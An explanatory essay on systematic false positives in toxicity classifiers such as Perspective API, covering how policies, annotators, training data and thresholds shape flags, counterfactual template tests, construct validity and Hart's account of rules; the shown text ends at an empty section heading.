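# What the Systematic Errors of Toxicity Classifiers Reveal About Unwritten Rules

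## Written rules, trained classifiers and what counts as an error

A toxicity classifier is a computer model that scores how likely a piece of text is to be toxic, hateful or abusive. Its makers train it on examples that people have labelled. Newspapers, forums and games companies use these models because they receive more comments than their staff can read, but the models misjudge some of the comments. *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* describes a test by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decisions, which ran 198 phrases through one such model, Perspective API, in English, French and German. One phrase was a courteous comment ending "This is my story, as a gay man". The model rated it 71% likely to be toxic in German, 30% in English and 5% in French. An English comment that began "As a Black woman" and went on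 to agree with the previous speaker scored 32%, while the same comment from "a French man" scored 3%.

The test is some years old and the model has changed since, so the numbers are out of date. But readers find nothing rude in the sentence, and the service published no rule that a comment should be marked down because its author is gay. Where the extra points came from depends on how a written policy becomes a decision about a comment, a process in which the policy's author makes rather few of the choices.

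### From policy to decision

Perspective is a good system to follow through these steps because outsiders know more about it than about most of its rivals. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 as a free service that returns a score for each comment a website sends. According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, over 1,000 partners, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, have used it in 18 languages, almost two billion times a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study it, including some by developers who used it to filter training text for language models.

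Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. It offers customers no direct help in moving to another service, and cites evolving AI capabilities and falling demand for a standalone tool as reasons for the closure. Much of the evidence on biased classifiers therefore concerns a product that will close within weeks. Perspective is also unusually open, and Hartmann and colleagues warn against reading the volume of criticism as a sign that it was worse than competitors nobody can inspect.

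The chain begins with a written policy, which is an organisation's written rules on harmful content, whether published or not. Jigsaw's staff wrote a one-sentence policy for Perspective. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. A newspaper that uses the service also has its own rules, which may differ from Perspective's. For example, a civil comment can still break a newspaper's rule against advertising.

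The instructions given to the people who label the training examples differ from the public definition. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, used interviews, documentation and code repositories to reconstruct how Jigsaw built the service. The instructions they found gave raters eight examples and described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". The public definition requires both rudeness and a likely departure, but the "or" in the instructions means that either is enough, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. For example, the invented comment "That is a stupid way to boil an egg" is rude but will not drive anyone out of a cookery forum, so it is toxic under the raters' instructions but not under the public definition.

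But Jigsaw seems to have used more than one wording. The documentation for Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw's public data, lists the raters' options, and "Toxic" there again means a rude comment that is also somewhat likely to make you leave. Raters had a written definition whichever wording applied to a given batch, so a comment that fails under the looser version breaks a written rule, even if the people posting comments never saw it.

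To label the comments, Jigsaw hired crowd workers through a company called Crowdflower. Rieder and Skop report that at least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. Jigsaw then merged the ratings into one label per comment. ModsysML's *Google*, a software maker's copy of Google's documentation, describes the calculation for a later arrangement with three to ten raters. If six out of ten raters tag a comment as toxic, its label is 0.6. The instructions leave raters to decide for themselves what "unreasonable" means, which they do in a few seconds per comment.

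In training, engineers choose the type of model and the data, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels. Rieder and Skop describe the result as a kind of statistical "if-then", in which certain words or combinations of words add to the score. No engineer decides how much the word "gay" should add. *Pinpointing the Bias*, a page of Google teaching material, gives the company's account of what went wrong. Jigsaw had checked the raters' labels before launch and found them accurate. After users complained, it looked again and found that most training comments containing terms for race, religion or gender were labelled toxic, and correctly so, because most online comments with those terms were abusive. There were too few friendly ones to teach the model otherwise. If Google is right, a harmless sentence got a high score even though everyone involved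 did their job properly. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Jigsaw kept part of the training data private.

The score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely a reader is to find the comment toxic. It does not measure severity, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can outscore a subtle threat. Whether the scores can be read as probabilities is disputed. In VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*, Jigsaw engineer Lucy Vasserman says that they already represent probabilities. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised them on a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, a mixture that no real comment section resembles. They argue that a score of 0.7 therefore does not mean that seven in ten such comments on an actual website are toxic. The model receives only the comment's text, with no information about who wrote it or to whom.

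Jigsaw and its contractors made all the choices described so far, but the customer sets the threshold, the score above which a text is flagged. In Coral, a commenting system for news sites, the default is 0.8, according to Coral's *Toxic Comments*, and each site can change it. Jigsaw told VentureBeat that most customers choose something between 0.7 and 0.9. The German sentence about the gay man, which scored 0.71, would be flagged at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8. The English one would not be flagged at either. AlgorithmWatch showed that a model raised the scores of certain harmless sentences, but whether any gay man's comment was removed depended on the threshold the site had chosen.

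Site managers consider staffing as well as harm when they pick that number. The guidance in ModsysML's copy suggests that a platform with few moderators might hold back only comments that score 0.9 or more, while a large publisher might review everything and spend its extra time on comments with uncertain, mid-range scores. Staffing therefore affects what counts as toxic on a site, though no toxicity policy mentions it.

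The customer also decides what a flag does. Coral first warns the commenter and invites a rewrite. If the new version still exceeds the threshold, Coral holds it until a moderator has reviewed it. The New York Times used the scores to order comments for its human moderators. FACEIT, a gaming platform, used them to issue warnings or bans, which users could appeal to a person, according to a Jigsaw press release. Conversation AI, the research group behind the models, advised against leaving moderation to the software at all, because "the models make too many errors".

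The enforced definition is the set of texts that a system in fact flags at the threshold its operator uses. It has no single author, because it depends on what Jigsaw's policy writers wrote, how several thousand crowd workers intuitively judged comments, what people happened to post on the internet, and where the operator set the threshold.

### When a flag is a mistake

A false positive is a harmless text that a system flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. If a forum receives 200 harmless posts and the classifier flags 40 of them, the rate is 20%, however many toxic posts the forum also receives. Suppose it also receives 100 toxic posts and the classifier catches 80. The classifier has then flagged 120 posts, a third of them harmless. A moderator can use that share to judge how far to trust a flag, but it changes whenever abuse surges, even if harmless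 posters fare the same as before. Comparisons between groups tend to use the false-positive rate because it better measures how the classifier treats harmless posters. If it flags 40 of 200 harmless posts that mention Muslims and 10 of 200 harmless posts that mention Norwegians, the rates are 20% and 5%.

All of these sums begin with a pile of posts that somebody has already declared harmless. On whose authority?

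The written policy is the obvious standard for what counts as an error, and it is good enough for the sentence about the gay man, but it quickly becomes harder to apply. Jigsaw's definition includes a prediction about behaviour that may be false. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which people spent less time on social media after toxic posts were removed from their feeds. Someone who applied the definition literally might therefore have to classify a good deal of abuse as non-toxic because it keeps people reading. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) also state in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a survey of the field, that no standard definition of toxic content exists.

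Computer scientists mostly use the annotators' labels instead. They set aside some of the labelled comments, run the finished model on them and count the disagreements. This is easy and gives a clear number, but a model that copied its annotators perfectly would have a false-positive rate of zero whatever the annotators believed. Google recounts that Perspective did well on this kind of test before users found its problem with identity terms. Annotators also disagree with one another. *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* (2021) found that participants disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments, counting disagreement over whether they would be comfortable seeing a comment on any platform.

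Another option is to ask the community concerned, meaning the people whose speech the system is judging or whom the text is about. VentureBeat describes research in which annotators rated phrases in African American English as more toxic than their general American equivalents, although speakers of the dialect understood them as harmless. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Kivlichan (2022) gave the same comments to separate pools of US raters who identified as African American, as LGBTQ, or as neither. Jigsaw's researchers found that the pools labelled the comments differently. Vasserman told VentureBeat that the company had not decided whether to average everyone's answers or to rely on a group's own members for content about that group. Members of a community also disagree with each other, so someone still has to choose whom to ask.

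The same flag can be correct by one of these standards and a mistake by another. Suppose someone posts "Love you queers, see you at the march" on a lesbian forum, and six of ten crowd workers, who see only the words, tag it as toxic. A flag on the post is correct by the annotators' labels. By the written policy it is a mistake, because nothing in the post is rude or likely to make anyone leave, and the forum's members would agree. The reverse can also happen. Most annotators may not tag a softly worded comment that gay teachers are lovely people who ought to work somewhere away from children. A flag on that comment would then be a false positive by their labels, though many gay readers would consider it correct.

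The choice of standard changes the statistics as well as the verdicts on single posts. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 40 of 200 harmless posts. If annotators decided which posts were harmless, members of the community might review the posts the annotators called toxic and judge 20 of them harmless. If the classifier had flagged all 20, the false-positive rate would rise from 20% to about 27% (60 out of 220) without any change to the classifier.

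### Dialect, group names and reclaimed words

Researchers who look for patterns in false positives have concentrated on African American English, identity terms and reclaimed slurs.

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It has its own vocabulary and a grammar as regular as that of any other variety. For example, "He be working late" means that he often works late, whether or not he is at work right now. Outsiders and software can mistake some everyday AAE expressions for swearing. In "That's a big-ass sandwich", "big-ass" just means very big, but VentureBeat notes, in discussing oversensitivity to the dialect, that tools like Perspective often flag comments containing "ass".

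An identity term is a word that names a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Black". "My Muslim neighbours brought us soup" contains one and insults nobody. (Garg and colleagues instead use the phrase for derogatory names for groups, which most people would call slurs.) According to the documentation that ModsysML copied, Perspective sometimes gives higher scores to comments with words like "black", "feminist" or "gay". In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues at Google Research (2022) set out to find false positives that they describe as harmless text misclassified "due to identity references". This is a causal claim, and establishing it requires showing that the identity term, and nothing else in the sentence, raised the score.

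A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves to express pride, affection or solidarity. "Queer" is a familiar English example. "Happy birthday to my favourite queer" is a kind message from one gay friend to another, but it could be a taunt from a hostile stranger. A classifier that receives only the text must give both messages the same score, so at any threshold it will either flag the greeting or let the taunt through.

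Jigsaw's definition does not tell anyone to flag a dialect, the name of a group or a friendly use of an old insult. Any system that handles millions of comments will make mistakes, and random ones would be a matter for quality control. But repeated mistakes on the same kinds of harmless text raise the question of whether the definition, as enforced, contains a criterion that nobody wrote.

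## When a pattern of errors shows an unwritten criterion

An unwritten criterion is a feature of a text that changes a system's decision even though it has no role in the written policy. Arguing that a classifier has one takes four steps.

1. The system flags harmless texts.
2. The flags follow a feature of those texts, such as the word "gay".
3. The feature still changes the decision when everything relevant to the policy stays the same.
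4. No written rule gives the feature that role.

### The evidence for each step

To show that the texts are harmless, someone has to judge them against the written policy. If the standard were annotators' labels, any dislike that the model had copied from the annotators would not count as an error. Judging by the policy does not settle every disagreement. When Perspective rated content as 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants in *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* agreed. A researcher who asks two like-minded colleagues could find many false positives or hardly any, depending on which colleagues they ask.

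To show that the flags follow a feature, the researcher has to count flags on harmless texts both with and without the feature. Even a long collection of absurd examples isn't enough, because it leaves out the count for texts without the feature.

Holding the content fixed is harder, but the argument depends on it because classifiers respond to thousands of words that no policy lists. Jigsaw's definition does not contain the word "idiot", but that does not make "idiot" an unwritten criterion, because calling someone an idiot is rude and the definition covers rudeness. Replacing "idiot" with "genius" changes the rudeness along with the word. The sentence "I am a gay man who runs a bakery" is not rude, and replacing "gay" with "tall" does not change that, so the policy could not explain a drop in the score. Researchers call such a swap a counterfactual substitution. When no single word can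 be swapped, as with a dialect, they compare many real posts that match in other respects, and some studies control for word choice this way.

Showing that no written rule exists requires checking the documents, including the raters' instructions and any internal lists. Many auditors who test a system's decisions for patterns have only black-box access, which means they can submit texts and read the scores but cannot see the model, its training data or its guidelines. They can check only whether the published rules mention a feature.

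### Toxicity and construct validity

Socioeconomic status can't be measured directly, as height can, so social scientists infer it from income, education, occupation and so on. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) call such a thing an unobservable construct, and the procedure that turns it into a number its operationalisation. The simplest operationalisation is income, which gives the wrong answer for a wealthy artist who earns very little. They argue that many of the harms people blame on biased software come from this kind of mismatch between what its makers meant to measure and what they measured.

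Jacobs (2021) points out in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* that toxicity is such a construct. In Perspective's case, Jigsaw's one-sentence definition states the construct, and the operationalisation is everything that follows, from the raters' instructions to the trained model.

Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. One of these, content validity, partly requires that the measure use all the observable properties relevant to the construct and no others. An unwritten criterion violates this requirement by adding an irrelevant property. Their closest parallel comes from American healthcare, where software chose patients for a programme of extra care. The construct was how much care a patient needed, but the software predicted how much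 the patient would cost. Black patients had cost less than white patients with comparable needs because they had worse access to care, and in one such model only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Good access to doctors could therefore improve a patient's chances of selection without anyone needing to write a rule that favoured it.

A measure has discriminant validity if it does not track some other construct by mistake. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, discuss measuring text that demeans social groups. A good measure of it should not simply rise with hostility, so they suggest checking how it scores texts that are hostile but demean no group. For a toxicity classifier, the equivalent would be to score friendly posts full of swearing. The test only works if we know whether swearing is supposed to count, and Jigsaw left that unclear. Perspective returns a separate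 score for profanity, and Hartmann and colleagues complain that Jigsaw never explained how such scores relate to toxicity as a whole.

Two classifiers can agree because they share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach count agreement with other measures as evidence of validity only if those measures have already been validated. Their example is COMPAS, software that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending and treats arrests as a stand-in for crimes. It would probably agree with any rival that made the same assumption, and both would reproduce patterns in whom the police arrest. Detoxify was trained on public data from Jigsaw, which also makes Perspective, so when both flag a friendly comment, the second flag adds little evidence to the first.

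The measure also has to be reliable, meaning that repeating the test later should give similar results. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which a later version moved about 10,000 texts in one widely used collection from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 the other way. Any unwritten criterion therefore belongs to a particular version of a model, and an audit from two years ago may describe a criterion that no longer applies.

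Some arguments about flags are over what the definition should be. Wallach and colleagues call these conceptual disputes and separate them from operational disputes, which are over whether the instrument follows the definition. In their example of a conceptual dispute, disabled people might object that a definition of demeaning text doesn't cover calling them "inspirational". If a classifier flagged "inspirational" anyway, it would be using an unwritten criterion, and some of the people affected might welcome that.

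### Other explanations for the same errors

Poor construct validity means that the scores do not match the definition, but this mismatch has at least five possible explanations that do not involve an unwritten criterion.

The errors may be random. A finished model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so "random" here means that the mistakes are unrelated to any feature of interest. In the forum example, the classifier flagged 40 of 200 harmless posts that mention Muslims and 10 of 200 that mention Norwegians. If those fifty flags had fallen on the 400 posts by chance, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in ten thousand tries. If the classifier had instead flagged 4 of 20 and 1 of 20, the rates would be the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. How the auditor found the feature also matters, because an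 auditor who tests a hundred irrelevant words can expect about five to pass the usual 5% significance test.

A gap between the rates at which a classifier wrongly flags two groups of posts can appear at one threshold and disappear at another. Suppose that 10 of 200 harmless posts about football and 10 of 200 about cooking score above 0.8, and that another 30 football posts and 10 cooking posts score between 0.7 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 flags 5% of each group, while a threshold of 0.7 flags 20% of the football posts and 10% of the cooking posts. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) makes the general point that equality between groups at one threshold is easily lost at another. Comparing the groups' scores across their whole range avoids this problem.

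A single threshold can also produce unequal false-positive rates when the scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose that 80% of the posts a classifier scores at 0.8 are toxic, as are 10% of those it scores at 0.1, whoever wrote them. A politics forum has 100 posts at each score, so 110 of its posts are harmless, 20 at 0.8 and 90 at 0.1. A threshold of 0.7 flags the 20, which is a false-positive rate of 18%. A gardening forum has 20 posts at 0.8 and 180 at 0.1, so 166 are harmless, and the same threshold flags 4 of them, or 2.4%. The gap comes from the different mix of posts, since the classifier treats gardeners no more leniently. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that error rates alone make it hard to tell whether a gap comes from discrimination or from such a difference in mix. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which discusses COMPAS, adds that insisting on equal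 rates means asking for a lower threshold for the group with fewer true cases. Here that would mean flagging gardening posts at scores too low to get a politics post flagged.

But accurate scores do not rule out an unwritten criterion. If most comments containing "gay" in Jigsaw's training data were abusive, as Google maintains, the word helped predict abuse, and a model that relied on it could be right on average. Still, the policy covers rude comments and does not extend to polite comments that share a word with them.

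Alternatively, the flags may follow a feature that the policy does name and that is common in one group's posts. For example, a site may ban swearing, and one group of users may swear a lot though nobody in the group minds. A researcher who asks that group which posts are harmless will find many false positives, all caused by the site's written rule.

Vagueness in the policy can also explain some of a classifier's decisions without an unwritten criterion. In *Persistent Questions*, the first chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart points out that some men are clearly bald and some clearly are not, while people could argue forever about a man with a fringe of hair. "Unreasonable" in Jigsaw's definition is vague in the same way. A system that always treats sarcasm as unreasonable has settled an open question in one of the permitted ways, and it is a stretch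 to say that it has added anything to the policy. But vagueness doesn't excuse errors in clear cases, such as flagging a polite comment by a gay baker, which isn't "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" on any reading. It also doesn't excuse a system that resolves borderline posts one way when they mention Muslims and the other way when they mention Norwegians. Each decision might be permissible by itself, but nothing in the policy permits treating the two groups differently.

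Finally, someone may have written the rule but not published it. Examples include internal slur lists, which some evidence suggests exist, and the looser instructions that Perspective's raters received. A person whose comment disappears can't tell an unpublished rule from an unwritten criterion, but the difference affects how a company can fix the problem. It can delete a word from a list, but nobody can identify the part of a trained model that concerns the word "gay".

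### Two groups and a swear word

A real gap between groups can arise even when group membership plays no part in the decisions. In an invented example, groups A and B each write 1,000 harmless posts, but group A swears more. In both groups, the system flags 50% of harmless posts that contain profanity and 2% of those that do not.

| | Profane posts | Flagged (50%) | Other posts | Flagged (2%) | Total flagged | False-positive rate |
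|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 150 | 700 | 14 | 164 | 16.4% |
| Group B | 100 | 50 | 900 | 18 | 68 | 6.8% |

Group A's harmless posts are more than twice as likely to be flagged. An auditor who reported only the last column would be accurate, but readers would probably conclude that the system penalizes the way group A writes in general. The gap disappears when the auditor compares profane and non-profane posts separately.

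If the system instead flagged 60% of group A's profane posts and 4% of its others, while group B's rates stayed the same, a gap would remain within each stratum, as statisticians call these subsets. Group A's false-positive rate would rise to 20.8%. At group B's rates it would be 16.4%, so 4.4 points of the 14-point gap need an explanation other than the amount of swearing. Because the model receives only text, the extra flags must come from something in the writing, such as grammar, spelling or place names. They might also still come from profanity, because "profane" lumps "damn" together with much stronger words, and group A may use the stronger ones more often. The auditor could check this by sorting the posts by how strong their profanity is and comparing the groups again.

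Adding controls until the gap disappears can mislead as badly as having too few, as Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) explain in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*. Omitted-variable bias arises when a comparison leaves out a legitimate factor, and the result suggests discrimination where there is none. Controlling for a factor that should not affect the decision hides discrimination instead, which is called included-variable bias.

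They illustrate included-variable bias with the American employment case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* In 1955 the company made a high school diploma a condition of promotion, which drastically reduced the number of eligible Black employees. A statistician who compared only employees with the same schooling would have found a smaller racial gap. But the diploma requirement was itself in dispute, and in 1971 the Supreme Court found that it had little to do with job performance.

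In our example, comparing posts that matched on profanity showed that the system did not respond to anything else about group A's writing. But the system was 25 times more likely to flag a harmless post if it contained a swear word. Whether that is a problem depends on the written policy. If the policy bans swearing, the flags follow a written rule, and the posts were harmless only by some other standard. If the policy bans only rude or disrespectful comments, "That was a fucking beautiful goal" breaks no rule, and profanity may be the unwritten criterion, one that harms group A more than group B. The auditor would still have to check that the profane posts were not also angrier.

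Something like this happens with Detoxify. Hartmann and colleagues quote a warning in its documentation that the model scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Swearing at someone plausibly counts as rude under the written definition, but swearing about a sunset does so much less plausibly, which weakens the defence that the definition already covers all swearing.

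### Habits and rules

Even if every step of the argument succeeds and every rival explanation fails, a critic can still object that it establishes only a regularity, not a rule. Hart gives the objection its best-known form in *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. He compares people who habitually go to the cinema on Saturday nights with people among whom men must take off their hats in church. Both groups behave uniformly, but nobody criticises a person for staying at home on Saturday, while a man who keeps his hat on in church can expect criticism, and people generally accept that his lapse is a good reason for it. At least some of them also regard the behaviour as a standard for the whole group, which Hart calls the internal aspect of a rule. Chess players, for example, all move the queen in the same way and also have views about how everyone ought to move it.

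A toxicity classifier has no such attitude, and in the best-known case the people around it had the opposite one. After early versions of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, Jigsaw published the failure and later ran a public competition to fix it, as Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge. Jigsaw treated the high score as the mistake. By Hart's test, the rule at Jigsaw was therefore that the word "gay" should make no difference, and the model's scores did not conform to it.

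One could object that this does not help the gay man, whose comment is held in a queue. If the site lets him revise it, as Coral does, it may go through once he removes the word "gay". After a few attempts he will know which words to leave out, much as if the rules page had listed them.

In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, the next chapter of the book, Hart describes people like this commenter, who do not accept a society's rules and attend to them only as signs of likely punishment. Such a person needs phrases like "I was obliged to do it", which the victim of an armed robbery might also say about handing over his money, but not "I had an obligation". The commenter can truthfully say that the software obliged him to drop the word, but not that he had a duty to drop it or did anything wrong by including it. So the reply holds for burdens and behaviour, but it fails if calling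 something a "rule" implies that somebody accepts it as a standard.

The people who run a site can make a classifier's pattern of errors more like a rule. Hart observes that if a legal system gives courts the last word on whether someone has broken a rule, people will inevitably treat the judgments as showing what the rules are, though only by "a somewhat shaky inference from particular decisions". A site doesn't have to give its classifier that kind of authority, but suppose its moderators stop reading the comments it holds, reject appeals by pointing to the score, and tell users that they have broken the rules on toxicity. The moderators are then criticising people for deviating from a pattern and treating the criticism as justified, which is most of what Hart requires for a rule. If they instead overturn the flags and apologise, they are treating the pattern as a mistake. The same pattern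 could therefore be a rule on one site but not on another, even if both use the same model and get the same scores.

"Criterion" is a safer word than "rule" because calling a feature a criterion means only that it changes the decision. An auditor who finds that "gay" raises the score still does not know the word's exact role, since many different rules would produce the same test results.

### Effect, intention and responsibility

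The statement that a classifier penalises gay men can include three separate claims: that the word "gay" affects the decision, that somebody meant it to, and that somebody is answerable for the effect.

The four steps can establish the effect, but not anyone's state of mind. American discrimination law separates the two. Jung and colleagues explain that disparate treatment concerns a discriminatory purpose, while disparate impact concerns an unjustified harm to a protected group, whatever the purpose. To win a constitutional claim about purpose, a plaintiff typically needs documents, such as an acknowledgement of an illegitimate motive, as well as statistics. In *Griggs*, the court found no evidence of a discriminatory purpose but still ruled against the company.

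The public record suggests that the disparities in Perspective's scores were unintentional, but outsiders cannot trace them to their source. Hartmann and colleagues call them "measurable but not explicable" because Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were or how they worked. Even an outsider who has proved that the model flags a dialect too often may not know whether the cause is the annotators, their instructions or the selection of texts.

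Responsibility does not depend on intention. Jacobs goes a little far in arguing that the assumptions built into a measurement are decisions even when the people who made them never discussed them. Nobody at Jigsaw decided that most online comments containing "gay" would be abusive, but somebody did decide to train a model on a sample of those comments and release it before checking how it scored the friendly ones. How much blame that deserves depends on what the company could reasonably have foreseen in 2017. The answer changes after users complained, because Jigsaw then knew about the effect and could reduce it. Its customers had less power, since they could not retrain the model, but a site manager who had read the warning about words like "gay" could still choose a threshold of 0.7 or 0.9, and decide whether to delete a comment automatically or ask a moderator to read it.

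## Constructed test sentences: identity terms, slurs and counter-speech

Real comments rarely come in pairs that differ by one word, so researchers who want to try a counterfactual substitution usually write the pairs themselves.

### One template, two fillers

A researcher starts with a template such as "Some people are ___", which should be harmless whichever word fills the gap. The researcher fills it with "gay" and then with "straight", submits both sentences to the classifier and subtracts one score from the other. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, report a toxicity model that rated the first sentence 98% likely to be toxic and the second 2%. Almost any threshold would flag the first sentence and pass the second, though neither is rude.

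In their notation, *f(x)* is the score of a text and *f(x′)* is its score after the swap. A classifier passes if |*f(x)* − *f(x′)*| stays within a chosen tolerance for every swap on a list of identity terms. When a text allows several swaps, they average the gaps. If "Some people are Catholic" scored 0.10 and "Some people are Canadian" scored 0.06 on the same model, the three gaps for the "gay" sentence would be 0.96, 0.88 and 0.92, averaging 0.92. Because the gaps are absolute values, the average alone doesn't show which word raised the score.

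The best-known scores of this kind come from Perspective in August 2017, six months after its launch. Jiang and Vosoughi (2020), in *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, list them for sentences of the form "I am a ___":

| Added before the noun | "man" | "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| white | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| black | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| gay black | 0.82 | 0.87 |

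The list gives "I am a gay white woman" twice, at 0.78 and 0.80, so small differences deserve little weight. The large ones are hard to dismiss, but what they show depends on the comparison. Adding "black" to "I am a man" raised the score by 60 points, and adding "white" raised it by 46. Most of the increase for "black" therefore came with the mention of any race rather than with being Black in particular, and the two sentences differed by 14 points.

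A word's effect on the score also varied by sentence. "Gay" added 37 points to "I am a man" and 2 points to "I am a black man". Scores cannot exceed 1, so high scores have less room to rise, but that explains only part of the difference. If we read the scores as probabilities, "gay" multiplied the odds of toxicity by about five in the first sentence and by about 1.1 in the second. An auditor who tested only one of these sentences would have badly misjudged the word's effect in the other.

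When Jiang and Vosoughi queried Perspective again in 2020, its scores on these sentences had clearly improved. But it still gave high scores to many harmless tweets, including 0.91 for one that swore in surprise at a spider web. The 2017 sentences were notorious by then, so better scores on them are only weak evidence of how the model handles sentences nobody has complained about.

### The Wikipedia comments and Jigsaw's repair

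In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Jigsaw's Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) looked for the cause in the training data. The model they studied was trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic. If the same was true of the training comments, roughly 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic.

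The same calculation gives about 48% for "queer" and 19% for "Muslim", but only 11% for "black", barely above the average. Google's later explanation, that most training comments with terms for race, religion or gender were toxic, doesn't fit "black" in this collection, even though the sentences with "black" had the highest scores in Perspective's 2017 results. Perspective may have learned the association from other data. Length may also have mattered, because toxic comments tended to be short, and a word can be more strongly associated with toxicity in short comments than in the whole collection.

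To correct the imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles containing the most skewed terms, until the toxic share of examples containing each term matched the overall share. They did this separately for comments of different lengths. They assumed that the passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 confirmed this for 99.5%. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 article passages chosen at random. They trained each version ten times because two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

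To test the models, the researchers filled templates, such as the harmless "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and the toxic "I hate all ___", with a wide range of identity terms. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then calculated the false-positive rate for each term, measured its distance from the overall rate and added up the distances. A total of zero would mean that harmless sentences were wrongly flagged at the same rate whichever group they named. The total was 74.1 for the original model, 77.7 for the control and 52.9 for the repaired model, 29% below the original.

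The random passages did not help, so the improvement must have come from the harmless uses of the identity terms. The skew in the training comments must therefore have caused at least part of the original problem. Few studies of toxicity classifiers establish a cause this directly. But most of the variation remained, and the experiment does not show whether more harmless examples would have removed it or whether it had another cause.

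The repair made almost no difference on ordinary Wikipedia comments. The original model scored a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one 96.0% of the time, compared with 95.9% for the repaired model. A company relying on this standard test would have had no reason to prefer either model.

Dixon and colleagues point out that biased scores don't always hurt the people whose comments receive them. If moderators read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others.

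### Hateful sentences and their harmless counterparts

Identity templates are too narrow to show how a classifier handles reclaimed slurs or counter-speech, which is writing that challenges hate. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a broader set of tests, based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American non-profits that deal with online hate. One interviewee complained that moderation systems catch people who quote an abuser to call him out.

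The researchers chose 29 of 59 candidate topics, keeping those on which they could write short English sentences that were clearly hateful or clearly harmless. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences and eleven contain harmless ones. Each harmless sentence differs minimally from a hateful one, so "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". Templates produced most of the sentences, with the same number for each of seven groups. Five trained annotators checked every sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the sentence and all others from the same template, which left 3,728 sentences.

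They tested four systems. Two were versions of BERT, an open language model from Google, which they trained on two collections of tweets labelled for hate speech. The other two were commercial products, Perspective and Two Hat's moderation service SiftNinja. They used Perspective's "identity attack" score, which is closer to hate speech than its general toxicity score, and counted anything over 50% as a flag. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system judged correctly.

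| Test | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Hateful slurs | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Neutral mentions of a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Harmless profanity | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Hateful profanity | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |

SiftNinja flagged none of the neutral mentions of identity terms, but this isn't evidence that it can tell them from hate, because it flagged only 9% of the hateful sentences in the whole collection. Even so, it flagged more than 80% of the sentences with reclaimed slurs.

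Perspective passed most neutral mentions, such as "I live with two immigrants", but only 54% of positive statements, such as "I love immigrants". A group's name alone was not enough to trigger a flag, but combining it with strongly emotional words seems to have made one more likely. Perspective also flagged 96% of sentences that reject a hateful idea, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". Its accuracy was nearly the same for sentences about each group, between 79.6% and 80.8%, so a test that looked only for differences between groups would have missed all of these errors.

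The researchers labeled the test sentences by their own definition of hate speech, which is abuse aimed at a protected group or its members. "Artists are parasites to our society" counts as harmless because artists are not a protected group, but it is rude, and a toxicity policy could cover it. The researchers therefore chose Perspective's identity attack score, whose description came closest to their definition. Perspective described an identity attack as a negative or hateful comment that targets someone because of their identity. A friendly sentence with a reclaimed slur does not meet that description, and neither does a complaint about someone else's racism.

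### What the swearing results rule out

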